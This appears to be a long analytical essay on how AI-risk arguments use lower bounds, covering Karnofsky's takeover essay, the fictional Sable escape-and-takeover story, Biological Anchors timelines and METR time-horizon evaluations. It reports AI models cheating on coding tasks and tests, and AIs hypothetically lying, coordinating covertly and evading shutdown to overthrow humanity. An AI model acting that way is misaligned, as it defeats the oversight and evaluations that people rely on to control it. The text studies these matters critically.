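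The closest experimental evidence on how the size of a claimed risk affects persuasion comes from older research on other dangers. O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures include 32 studies comparing messages that portrayed the audience as more or less vulnerable to a threat. Portraying greater vulnerability was more persuasive on average, with an effect of 0.159, but the expected range of effects in a new study was −0.245 to 0.516. If this carries over to AI, claiming a higher risk will usually persuade more people but will sometimes backfire.

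### What the listener has to know

In the earlier example, hearing "at least 1 per cent" lowered the listener's average estimate from 20 to 6 per cent, but the estimate stayed at 20 if the listener knew that the speaker would have said it regardless. Real listeners may only suspect this. If the listener sees a one in four chance that the speaker is using a skeptic's number and would do so whatever they believed, the average falls only to about 12 per cent. With an even chance, it falls to 16. A brief reminder that the number is the skeptic's could therefore prevent much of the drop, even if some listeners don't entirely believe it.

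Stating the speaker's own view should work better still, as Soares's advice to speak plainly implies. A listener who already knows that the speaker's estimate is 50 per cent can't learn anything about it from "even 1 per cent would be enough". Similarly, the students who read about James's mathematical talent before his punctuality already knew about the talent when they reached the weaker praise.

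Advocates may worry that a high estimate will put skeptics off. There is little direct evidence on this. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that intense language made almost no difference to persuasiveness (an average effect of 0.018 across 15 studies). But that finding is about wording, and skeptics might object to a very high number itself, even when it is stated calmly.

It also matters whether the listener already holds the premise. In the earlier example, the risk is 3 per cent if progress is slow and 20 per cent if it is fast. For someone certain that progress will be slow, 3 per cent is the whole risk. If they had assumed the risk was close to zero, the argument gives them a reason to raise their estimate. Xu and Petty's results suggest that they may also be more willing to listen to someone who takes their view seriously.

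The same argument can lower an undecided listener's estimate by more. If they think slow and fast progress are equally likely, and accept both risk figures, their estimate is 11.5 per cent. Hearing an expert grant slow progress might make that view seem more sensible. If they then consider it 80 per cent likely, their estimate falls to 6.4 per cent, although the expert never claimed that progress would be slow.

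## Arguments that assume weaker AI than their authors expect

Many skeptics accept that an AI vastly smarter than people would be dangerous, but doubt that anyone will build one. Without disputing this doubt, an advocate can argue that much weaker AI would be dangerous too. Holden Karnofsky did this in 2022, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did something similar in their 2025 book. Readers often mistook the weaker AI for a prediction, sometimes because the writers presented it like one.

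### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The usual argument, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relies on an AI with "cognitive superpowers", such as planning better than any human. Karnofsky told readers already convinced by that argument that they could skip ahead, and asked the rest to assume that AIs would be only about as capable as people. These AIs would have no bodies, but could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.

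Developing (or "training") an AI system takes far more computing than running a copy of it afterwards. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore have enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky based his figures on Biological Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing such an AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would use 10¹⁴ per second:

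10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this number with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion, and with the US armed forces, which the copies would outnumber by more than a hundred to one. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same machines. He thought there could quickly be billions of them.

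Not all of Karnofsky's inputs are cautious. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using that estimate with the same training run would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He chose his figures for both training and running to fit AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036. He notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his do, so they must also put training compute more than ten times higher.

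Karnofsky also left out the question of whether AIs would attack, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. His argument therefore sets a floor on what hostile AIs could do, but not on the overall risk. If such AIs would win nine times in ten, but have only a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile together, the risk is 0.9 per cent. Karnofsky thought a high chance of winning was already enough to worry people, since very few things could end civilisation if they tried. That is a good reason to investigate, but it tells a skeptic who is confident that AIs won't be hostile nothing new.

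One long response to Karnofsky's essay summarised it as a forecast of human-level AI by 2036, with up to hundreds of millions of copies soon afterwards. The writer, who claimed no special expertise, argued that a government would probably have to help pay for the training run, which would cost $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. China and the United States would be competing fiercely by then, the writer thought, and might put the AIs to work on weapons and mining before the scientific research that Karnofsky had in mind. The writer also doubted that any organisation could absorb so many new workers at once, because a manager given a thousand new staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy before the staff could do anything useful.

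These are sensible questions about a forecast, but they weaken a lower bound only if the answers imply that the AIs would be less dangerous, and some imply the opposite. For example, the writer expected a country in second place to cut corners on safety. The management problem supports the skeptic, because copies that nobody can organise accomplish less. But the writer still found an AI takeover plausible, and didn't think it depended on having so many copies.

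Karnofsky partly encouraged this reading by giving a year and a headcount. He explains only in a footnote that Cotra's report is "a bounding exercise" and that he interpreted it more literally "for concreteness and simplicity".

Other readers understood the concession but didn't stick to it. One commenter asked how a population of human-level AIs would differ from a population of humans with different goals, such as a rival country. Two people answered that the AIs wouldn't stay at human level for long, though one of them suspected that Karnofsky wouldn't want to argue that way. That answer is a poor defence of this argument because it drops the granted premise as soon as someone tests it. Karnofsky kept to the premise in his reply, saying that one human population has sometimes overpowered another and that AIs could end up with the numbers and resources to overpower everyone.

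A smarter AI could do anything a human-level one could, so if hostile human-level AIs would win, hostile superintelligent ones would too. It is less clear that the human-level ones would win. One commenter pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed. Another thought AIs would need many thousands of robots, perhaps a million, to run power stations and factories without people. A third replied that AIs could rely on existing computer chips and scrap for decades. Karnofsky described ways AIs might find human allies and avoid being shut down, but called that part speculative.

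### Yudkowsky's lower-bound model

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky assumed a very powerful AI rather than a weak one, but tried to be cautious about the technology it would use. He claimed that such an AI could easily make itself independent of human infrastructure, and his usual example was nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the molecular scale. He thought that earlier analysis had established the least that nanotechnology could do, and that "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". In his "lower-bound model", the AI gets unwitting people to make tiny self-copying machines, which it then uses to kill everyone.

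Yudkowsky also called the machines "diamondoid bacteria". A computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale looked into how close anyone was to building them and found that the phrase didn't appear in the scientific literature. Yudkowsky seems to have coined it around 2021. But in the early 2000s, a small group of scientists had started a research programme on assembling diamond-like materials atom by atom, and they hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030.

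Nearly all the researchers in the nanofactory programme worked on theory. In one simulation, the better of two designs for a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond failed four times out of five, though a later paper claimed that it would work reliably. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months with a few poor images of its surface. A physicist who looked into the programme found hardly any mention of it after 2013, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if possible at all. AI might not shorten this much, because people would still have to prepare samples and work out why experiments had failed.

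One reader complained that the physicist's critique was mostly beside the point because Yudkowsky was writing about what a superintelligence could do, and the evidence was about what a few human researchers had managed. The reader argued that a critic should identify a physical limit, such as a chemical reaction that needs more energy than a tiny machine could store. The physicist replied that the critique was meant to examine one method Yudkowsky had proposed, not to refute AI risk as a whole. Another reader added that the problems human researchers ran into are the only detailed evidence anyone has.

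The complaint is unfair because Yudkowsky called nanotechnology a lower bound, not just one of many things a superintelligence might try, and wrote that it definitely looked physically attainable. The physicist defeated that claim by showing that nobody knows whether it is attainable. Even a much more worried reader, imagining a million superintelligences working on the problem for a few years, gave the diamond version only about a 5 per cent chance. The same reader's wild guess for some other kind of very powerful nanofactory was 50 per cent. That is alarming, but a technology with an even chance of being impossible can't serve as a lower bound on what an AI could do.

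Superintelligence could still be dangerous even though this lower bound fails. One commenter expected an AI to use simpler and more conventional methods, and another thought that weaker AIs would have made humans obsolete long before nanotechnology mattered. But the failure does weaken the more specific claim that everyone could die without warning, because an AI that can't build molecular machines would probably need factories and supply chains, which people might notice.

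The writer Émile Torres cited the exotic example of "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk. An advocate who wants to show the least that AI could do should probably choose the most ordinary example that works.

### Is Sable a floor or an illustration?

Three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) are about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from Galvanic, the company that made it, and takes over the world. Their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that they deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much until it has already won. They wanted to show that their main argument doesn't require runaway self-improvement. This is an *a fortiori* argument, because if even Sable would win, an AI that improved itself faster would too.

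*Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, describes the story differently, as an illustration that ties together the arguments from Part I, which "are what ultimately carry the case". It says the real future is likely to be messier and stranger than any story readers would accept, and so calls this one "more plausible, and thus less realistic". It also sketches other ways the story could start. In one, AI progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is never a breakthrough, and AIs gradually take over more of the economy until one day they could push people aside if they tried.

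They describe Sable's spread as deliberately slow in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, and a list of questions about the story calls the ending their best guess. So the story makes three kinds of claim:

| Part of the story | Yudkowsky and Soares's description | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The setup | "plausible and easy to write" | Illustration |
| How Sable spreads | "especially slow and comprehensible" | Cautious assumption that understates the danger |
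| The ending | "actual best guess" about what is physically possible | Best estimate |

Someone who has only read the book could easily miss these differences, and they affect which criticisms are fair. An illustration only has to be possible, so if one detail is wrong, another can replace it. If Sable is supposed to be a floor, each step has to be something an AI of its ability could do against people as competent as the ones it would face.

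Clara Collier assessed the story as an argument in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk. She wrote that the story relies heavily on a fast takeoff, a sharp rise in AI ability from below human level to far above it, and that the book barely defends this idea. She also poked fun at the story's molecular machines. The MIRI colleague replied that the machines and the rapid self-improvement both come after Sable controls the planet, so neither helps it win.

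Collier replied in the comments that she had been wrong to call the premise an intelligence explosion, but she thought the story still needed a sharp jump. In the story, Galvanic sets Sable to think for sixteen hours one night, and Sable develops a new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter argued that earlier AIs in the story probably had the same idea but couldn't carry it out, and that the technical advances behind Sable were no bigger than those between real models.

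Collier's reply is the best argument on the critics' side. If Sable is only a stronger version of existing AI, then what developers learn from existing AI should help them contain it. If it is so different that those lessons are useless, the story depends on a jump after all. A defender could say that safeguards that work on weaker AIs might still fail on a clever enough one. Collier thinks that depends on the particular AI and safeguard, and that the story just assumes the safeguard will fail.

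AI in Context's video retelling partly answered the first half of Collier's objection. It dropped two of Sable's advances: a human-like long-term memory and a technique that improves its performance as it runs on more machines. AI in Context explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* that "more capable versions of the technology we already have might be sufficient". This version is closer to a lower bound because it has fewer disputed premises. But it also makes Sable more like the AIs that developers have already studied, which strengthens the other half of Collier's objection.

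Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, focused more on the people in the story. Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies notice the cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and when Sable starts a plague, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus found all this unrealistic. He also pointed out that people could make every obstacle Sable gets past harder, for example by tightening security at AI companies or using cheaper AIs to watch the powerful ones.

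By this account, Yudkowsky and Soares make cautious assumptions about Sable's abilities but assumptions about its opponents that favor it. They would dispute that they favor Sable. On the website, they say they made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge, but still not careful enough, partly for realism. But realistic carelessness isn't a cautious assumption, and if Kraus is right, Galvanic's carelessness isn't realistic either. A story whose assumptions err in both directions can't establish a lower bound, because nobody knows which errors are larger.

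Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one. Suppose an AI had ten independent ways to take over, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one worked would be 89 per cent, and a critic who ruled one out would lower it only to 87. So it can be reasonable to answer an attack on one detail by saying that the AI would have done something else. But Kraus's objections involve better testing and more suspicious governments, which would make nearly all ten routes harder. If they cut each route's chance from 20 per cent to 5, the chance that at least one worked would fall to 40 per cent.

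In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected to the storytelling itself. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the question. They complained that a third of the book is about Sable, and that the chapter explaining why AIs would have alien goals relies on more fiction and almost no experiments. They also think the arguments Sable illustrates lack evidence, so replying that Sable is only an illustration doesn't fully answer them. If they are right, making Sable more realistic wouldn't help either.

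Collier and Kraus are less dismissive. Kraus thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Collier said she would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. A story about how an AI could win supports that claim much better than it supports the one in the actual book's title.

### Setting rogue AI aside

The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a different concession in the text of a 2025 talk. He assumes that superintelligence exists, but argues that the basic danger doesn't depend on whether it escapes human control. He had noticed that people who find rogue AI implausible often dismiss the whole risk.

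Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Superintelligent AI would speed up such discoveries and make them available to people who now lack the skill to use them. Developers can train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but he doubts this will last. Armies and some open-source groups will want AIs without restrictions, and he cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt suggesting that people can undo an open model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

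How bad this could get depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that one exists. Nielsen says nobody knows of such a recipe yet, so his lower bound also rests on an unproven assumption, though unlike Yudkowsky he doesn't present it as settled. He thinks the best reply to his argument is that institutions will adapt, as they have to most earlier inventions. He expects adaptation to work for a while, but to fail if AI's abilities grow faster than institutions can respond.

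If the world is vulnerable in this way, the lower bound on risk probably holds, because rogue AI would usually add to the danger from people. However, an AI that disobeys its owners might also refuse to help a murderer.

Listeners often misunderstand Nielsen's concession. Some defend the likelihood of rogue AI as if he had denied it, and others conclude that he worries only about misuse. He says he is "emphatically not saying" either of these things.

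Nielsen then argues that research on alignment and control may do more harm than good, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. His concession can't support this conclusion. The conclusion might be right if AI could never go rogue, but he hasn't argued that, and if AI could go rogue, the same research might prevent a catastrophe. One commenter also suggested that a well-aligned superintelligence could refuse to develop technologies that human institutions couldn't handle. Setting rogue AI aside is a fair way to show that some danger would remain without it, but people deciding which research to support have to take rogue AI into account.

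### When events overtake a concession

In 2022 Karnofsky suggested that AIs might coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. He also expected that, well before any takeover, people would occasionally catch individual AIs stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, and that the world would go on using AI anyway.

By 2025, people had caught AIs doing similar things. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote a list of examples from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, including one of Anthropic's Claude models regularly cheating on coding tasks. People kept using AI, and according to Collier, ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users that year.

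Karnofsky's essay takes as a premise that AIs would unite to overthrow humanity, and cheating on coding tasks doesn't show that they would. One commenter asked how AIs could trust each other enough to coordinate, since a human overseer could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Cooperation among copies of one company's AI would only partly answer this, because the commenter was mainly thinking of AIs with different owners.

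"Human-level" is also hard to use as a concession, because AI's abilities are uneven. AI overtook the best human players of chess and Go years ago, so someone who says "even if AI never gets beyond human level" is granting something already false in those games. In other kinds of work, they may be assuming more than AI can do, so they have to say which abilities they mean.

Some arguments grant a limit on AI's abilities and derive a lower bound on risk from it. If that bound is weighted by the probability that the limit holds, it falls to zero once AI passes the limit. The speaker can still argue that stronger AI would be at least as risky, but there is little point in granting a limit that even skeptics no longer believe in. A listener who mistakes the concession for a forecast will also think the speaker expects AI to do less than it already has.

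Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks are those AI already shows on a smaller scale. By that standard, each new kind of misbehaviour in real AIs makes a larger version of it more plausible. But they think developers can fix such problems from one AI model to the next.

These skeptics also accept that AIs will become powerful enough to resist human control in some circumstances, and mainly doubt that AIs will want to kill everyone. Karnofsky's essay is unlikely to persuade them because it assumes weaker AIs but still assumes they are hostile. An advocate would do better to grant that AIs will mostly behave well and argue from there, as Nielsen does.

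## AI timelines and test results reported as limits

Karnofsky took his figures for running hundreds of millions of AIs from Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020), which he called a bounding exercise. Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated when people would be able to afford the computing for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Many people came to call 2052 her prediction, and whether it was one has been disputed ever since.

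### From brains to dates

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody knew how many more operations transformative AI would need, so Cotra based several guesses on biology.

One guess at the computing needed to train a transformative AI is the amount a human brain does while growing up. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years (roughly a billion seconds), only ten times as many as GPT-3's training. Without any adjustment, that is probably too low, because a baby's brain starts with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and an AI starts with almost none.

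Other guesses are based on a neural network about the size of a brain that learns by trial and error. The computing needed then depends on how long each try lasts. A year has about 30 million seconds, so a task that takes a year to attempt needs about 30 million times as much computing per try as one that takes a second. The largest guess assumes that researchers would have to repeat evolution to get a mind, so it counts the computing done by the brains of every animal that ever lived, most of which were nematode worms.

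Cotra projected how fast AI companies would increase their spending, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. She used these projections to estimate when each amount of computing would become affordable. She then weighted the guesses and combined them into a probability for each year.

The estimates that assume very long tries and the one based on evolution can serve as upper bounds. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that by 2060 developers should be able to afford arguably the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and by 2100 as much computing as evolution used. He didn't expect anyone to build AI in such a wasteful way, but a more efficient method would only bring AI sooner.

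An upper bound on when AI will arrive also gives a lower bound on the probability that it arrives by a given date. Suppose the wasteful method has a 50 per cent chance of becoming affordable by 2052, and AI will arrive by the time it does. The chance that AI arrives by 2052 is then at least 50 per cent.

For this to work, the wasteful method must be able to produce transformative AI, and developers need the right data and training tasks as well as enough computing power. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, such as 2025, because a few years isn't long enough to put everything else in place. She expected it to underestimate the chance for dates as distant as 2075, because somebody would probably have found a different route by then. By her account, the probabilities are therefore lower bounds only for the later dates.

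### Was 2052 a bound or a forecast?

Yudkowsky criticized the report in 2021, in a dialogue between himself and a fictional Open Philanthropy. He treated it as an estimate of the date, and thought its many calculations would lend authority to a number that rested on guesses. He expected the first successful AI to use a method that Cotra's quantities didn't describe. He also brought up Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, which fits the 2020 report's median of about 2050.

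Karnofsky responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism didn't apply to a bound, which doesn't require knowing how people will build AI. He answered the joke about thirty years by pointing out that his own median was forty years away, and that several people he knew had read the same report and expected AI within fifteen.

Yudkowsky's dialogue does contain one objection to the upper bound itself. When his fictional opponent asks whether the calculation at least gives a "soft upper bound" on the computing required, Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows the method would work at all. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. This is the right way to challenge an upper bound, because the calculation supports one only if the method would work with that much computing.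 Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT approach would probably work.

The evidence so far favours Karnofsky on this point. The retrospective found that AI kept improving predictably with more computing power, and that the kind of shift in method Yudkowsky expected had not happened by 2026. However, developers did change their methods, most notably by letting models compute for longer before answering, so this doesn't clearly test his prediction about GPT-3.

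The evidence about what Cotra meant is more mixed than Karnofsky suggested. He quoted a passage in which she reasons that her probabilities should be underestimates, since her model covers only one of many routes to AI. But the same set of quotations includes her conclusion that other distortions push the opposite way, and that the most reasonable reading is "a rough central estimate". Some of her technical advisers still considered the numbers low. Yudkowsky had good reason to treat 2052 as a best estimate, because Cotra had called it something very similar.

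Her method also encouraged that reading. By itself, the guess based on evolution suggests the latest date by which AI should arrive. In a weighted average, it makes the median date later, while the guess based on one lifetime makes it earlier. The retrospective found that these effects roughly cancel, so an estimate using only a brain-sized network trained on tries lasting hours to days would have given almost the same date. The weighted average is therefore a central estimate, even though some of the guesses in it are ceilings.

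Karnofsky gave his own probabilities, along with the range of answers he could sympathise with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Answers he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His probabilities were lower than Cotra's, so he wasn't using hers as a floor. He reached 50 per cent eight years later than she did, and gave about 67 per cent for 2100 where she gave almost 80. He explained that he would be mildly surprised if AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would have called that a 60 to 65 per cent chance, but he lowered the figure because he thought people who predict something so dramatic carry a burden of proof. So two of the three probabilities in an essay about bounding were best estimates, adjusted in the skeptics' favour.

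Karnofsky mainly wanted to reach people who thought transformative AI was nowhere close and not worth considering. A ceiling of 2060 or 2100 is a good answer to them. He also said that Biological Anchors gave people who expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds. He suspected that Yudkowsky was partly reacting to critics who wanted him to change his mind because of it. Those critics would have been misusing a ceiling, because showing that AI should arrive by 2060 is no evidence that it won't arrive by 2030.

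### How the estimate has held up

Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices were close to what happened, but she was much further off on algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the actual gain at about 200 per cent. With the smaller errors included, her model projected that effective computing would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while it grew by a factor of 10.7. Growing a trillionfold takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

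In 2025 John Crox put the newer data into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got a date of 2030. Davidson had originally got 2043.

Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate came mostly from a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a given result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She then lowered that rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tests than they would on the much broader problem of transformative AI. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough inputs, and mentioned the estimate of algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

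According to the retrospective, Cotra's conclusion was twenty years too late. If AI does arrive around 2030, that is a fair criticism of a forecast. It would not be a criticism of an upper bound, because an upper bound allows for any earlier date, and all of Cotra's main errors made the date too late. Allowing for any earlier date also makes an upper bound easy to defend, but someone in 2020 who needed to know whether to prepare for AI within ten years would have learned little from hearing that it should arrive by 2060.

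The limits at the early end have done worse. Cotra gave arrival by 2031 only a 10 per cent chance, and Crox's date is a year earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, another analyst, had judged the model overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 per cent, which set a ceiling on the probability. If the forecasts near 2030 are right, that ceiling was a mistake. A calculation about a wasteful method can't support such a ceiling, because it can't rule out a more efficient one. Karnofsky had other reasons, such as the time needed to collect data, but they were much less detailed than the calculations.

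Many people still expect AI later than 2030. The retrospective describes forecasts from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040.

### What a time horizon measures

Biological Anchors also helped make "time horizon" a common term in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, uses it to mean the length of the tasks a model can do. In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16hrs".

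METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes a programmer about eight hours. METR then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on the longer ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is:

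ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. If *b* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

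A time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI can work by itself. AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the main researchers behind the measure tried to correct this misreading and warned that people overstate the measure's precision. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

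### Why METR wrote "at least"

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR published the result for Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The words "at least" in the result meant that the estimate had reached the end of the range METR could measure.

A test of five tasks does little to distinguish a good model from a very good one. A model with a 50 per cent chance of passing each task would pass at least four about 19 per cent of the time, while one with an 80 per cent chance would pass fewer than four about 26 per cent of the time. METR runs each task six times, but this helps less than it seems to, because a model often gets the same result on all six runs.

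Test tasks were already in short supply in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours and *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in that range. METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

METR reported a horizon of "at least 16hrs", but its 95 per cent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the data were compatible with a true horizon of 10 hours. The statistical floor is 8.5 hours. If the interval leaves equal chances at each end, as such intervals usually do, METR could be 97.5 per cent confident that the horizon was higher than that. "At least 16hrs" sounds like a firmer minimum, the kind a bathroom scale gives when its needle is at the 150 kg limit and the person on it must weigh at least that much.

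The interval also omits some sources of uncertainty. In a March 2026 note, METR tried other reasonable ways to model the data. Most of them lowered the recent 50 per cent horizons, though they often raised the 80 per cent ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting the people who failed a task would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

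The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some readers dropped the qualification. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview hits 16hr eval window* (2026) left "at least" out of its headline and summary, and the summary called the result a sign of "upper-bound capability growth". The body of the article gave the "at least" and the interval correctly. Someone who read only the headline and summary would think METR had measured 16 hours, or perhaps that 16 hours was the most the model could manage.

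*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, extrapolated from the 12-hour horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It also noted that Mythos Preview had completed two of three research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours. An 87-hour horizon is consistent with the words "at least 16hrs", but METR's interval makes it look too high, at least for the early version that METR tested. Two successes out of three are too few to settle the matter.

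METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR can now report longer horizons, but with less certainty about what they mean, because it had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and they warn in the rest of the title that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

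### What passing and failing a test show

A test result is often a floor on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time, while one that completes it without cheating can do it. METR allows for this by first trying each model on separate practice tasks, where its staff choose the software that connects the model to its tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. They also check afterwards whether the model had enough compute to finish.

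Passing a test can also mislead. A model may cheat, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and change the scores if necessary. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the task topics are public, which lets a company train for them, perhaps unintentionally. A time horizon is also a fitted estimate rather than a record of what a model did, so it can be too high even if every success was genuine. For these reasons, the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview wasn't a lower bound, although each task the model completed did show something it could do.

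AI companies' safety policies often treat a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability as lacking that ability, and therefore as safe to release. How much a failure proves depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability. Suppose a model without the ability never passes, and the testers start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has it. If careful testing would reveal the ability 90 per cent of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 9 per cent. If hurried testing would reveal it only half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 33 per cent.

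Developers also can't use a test to show that a model lacks an ability once the model passes it. Anthropic had used tests to rule out some advanced research abilities in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest possible scores on them. The company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague working remotely, and they said no. Their answers are useful evidence because they use the model, but they work for the company that wanted to release it.

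METR had a similar problem in June 2026 with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but reported in its summary of the evaluation that it couldn't. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgment would need more time and tests.

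By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the company it was evaluating. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR considered these alongside what it knew about earlier models and used its own tests as a supplement. In its November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR judged it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. These assessments are useful best estimates by informed people, but they are not limits established by testing.

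The November update to METR's chart included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed new tests for AI and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Faisal's headline was that AI "still fails the judgment test". That describes the result accurately, but METR had only a few such tasks, and one model came close to the required standard, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The result is good evidence that AI had a weakness in late 2026, but it gives little reason to think the weakness will last.

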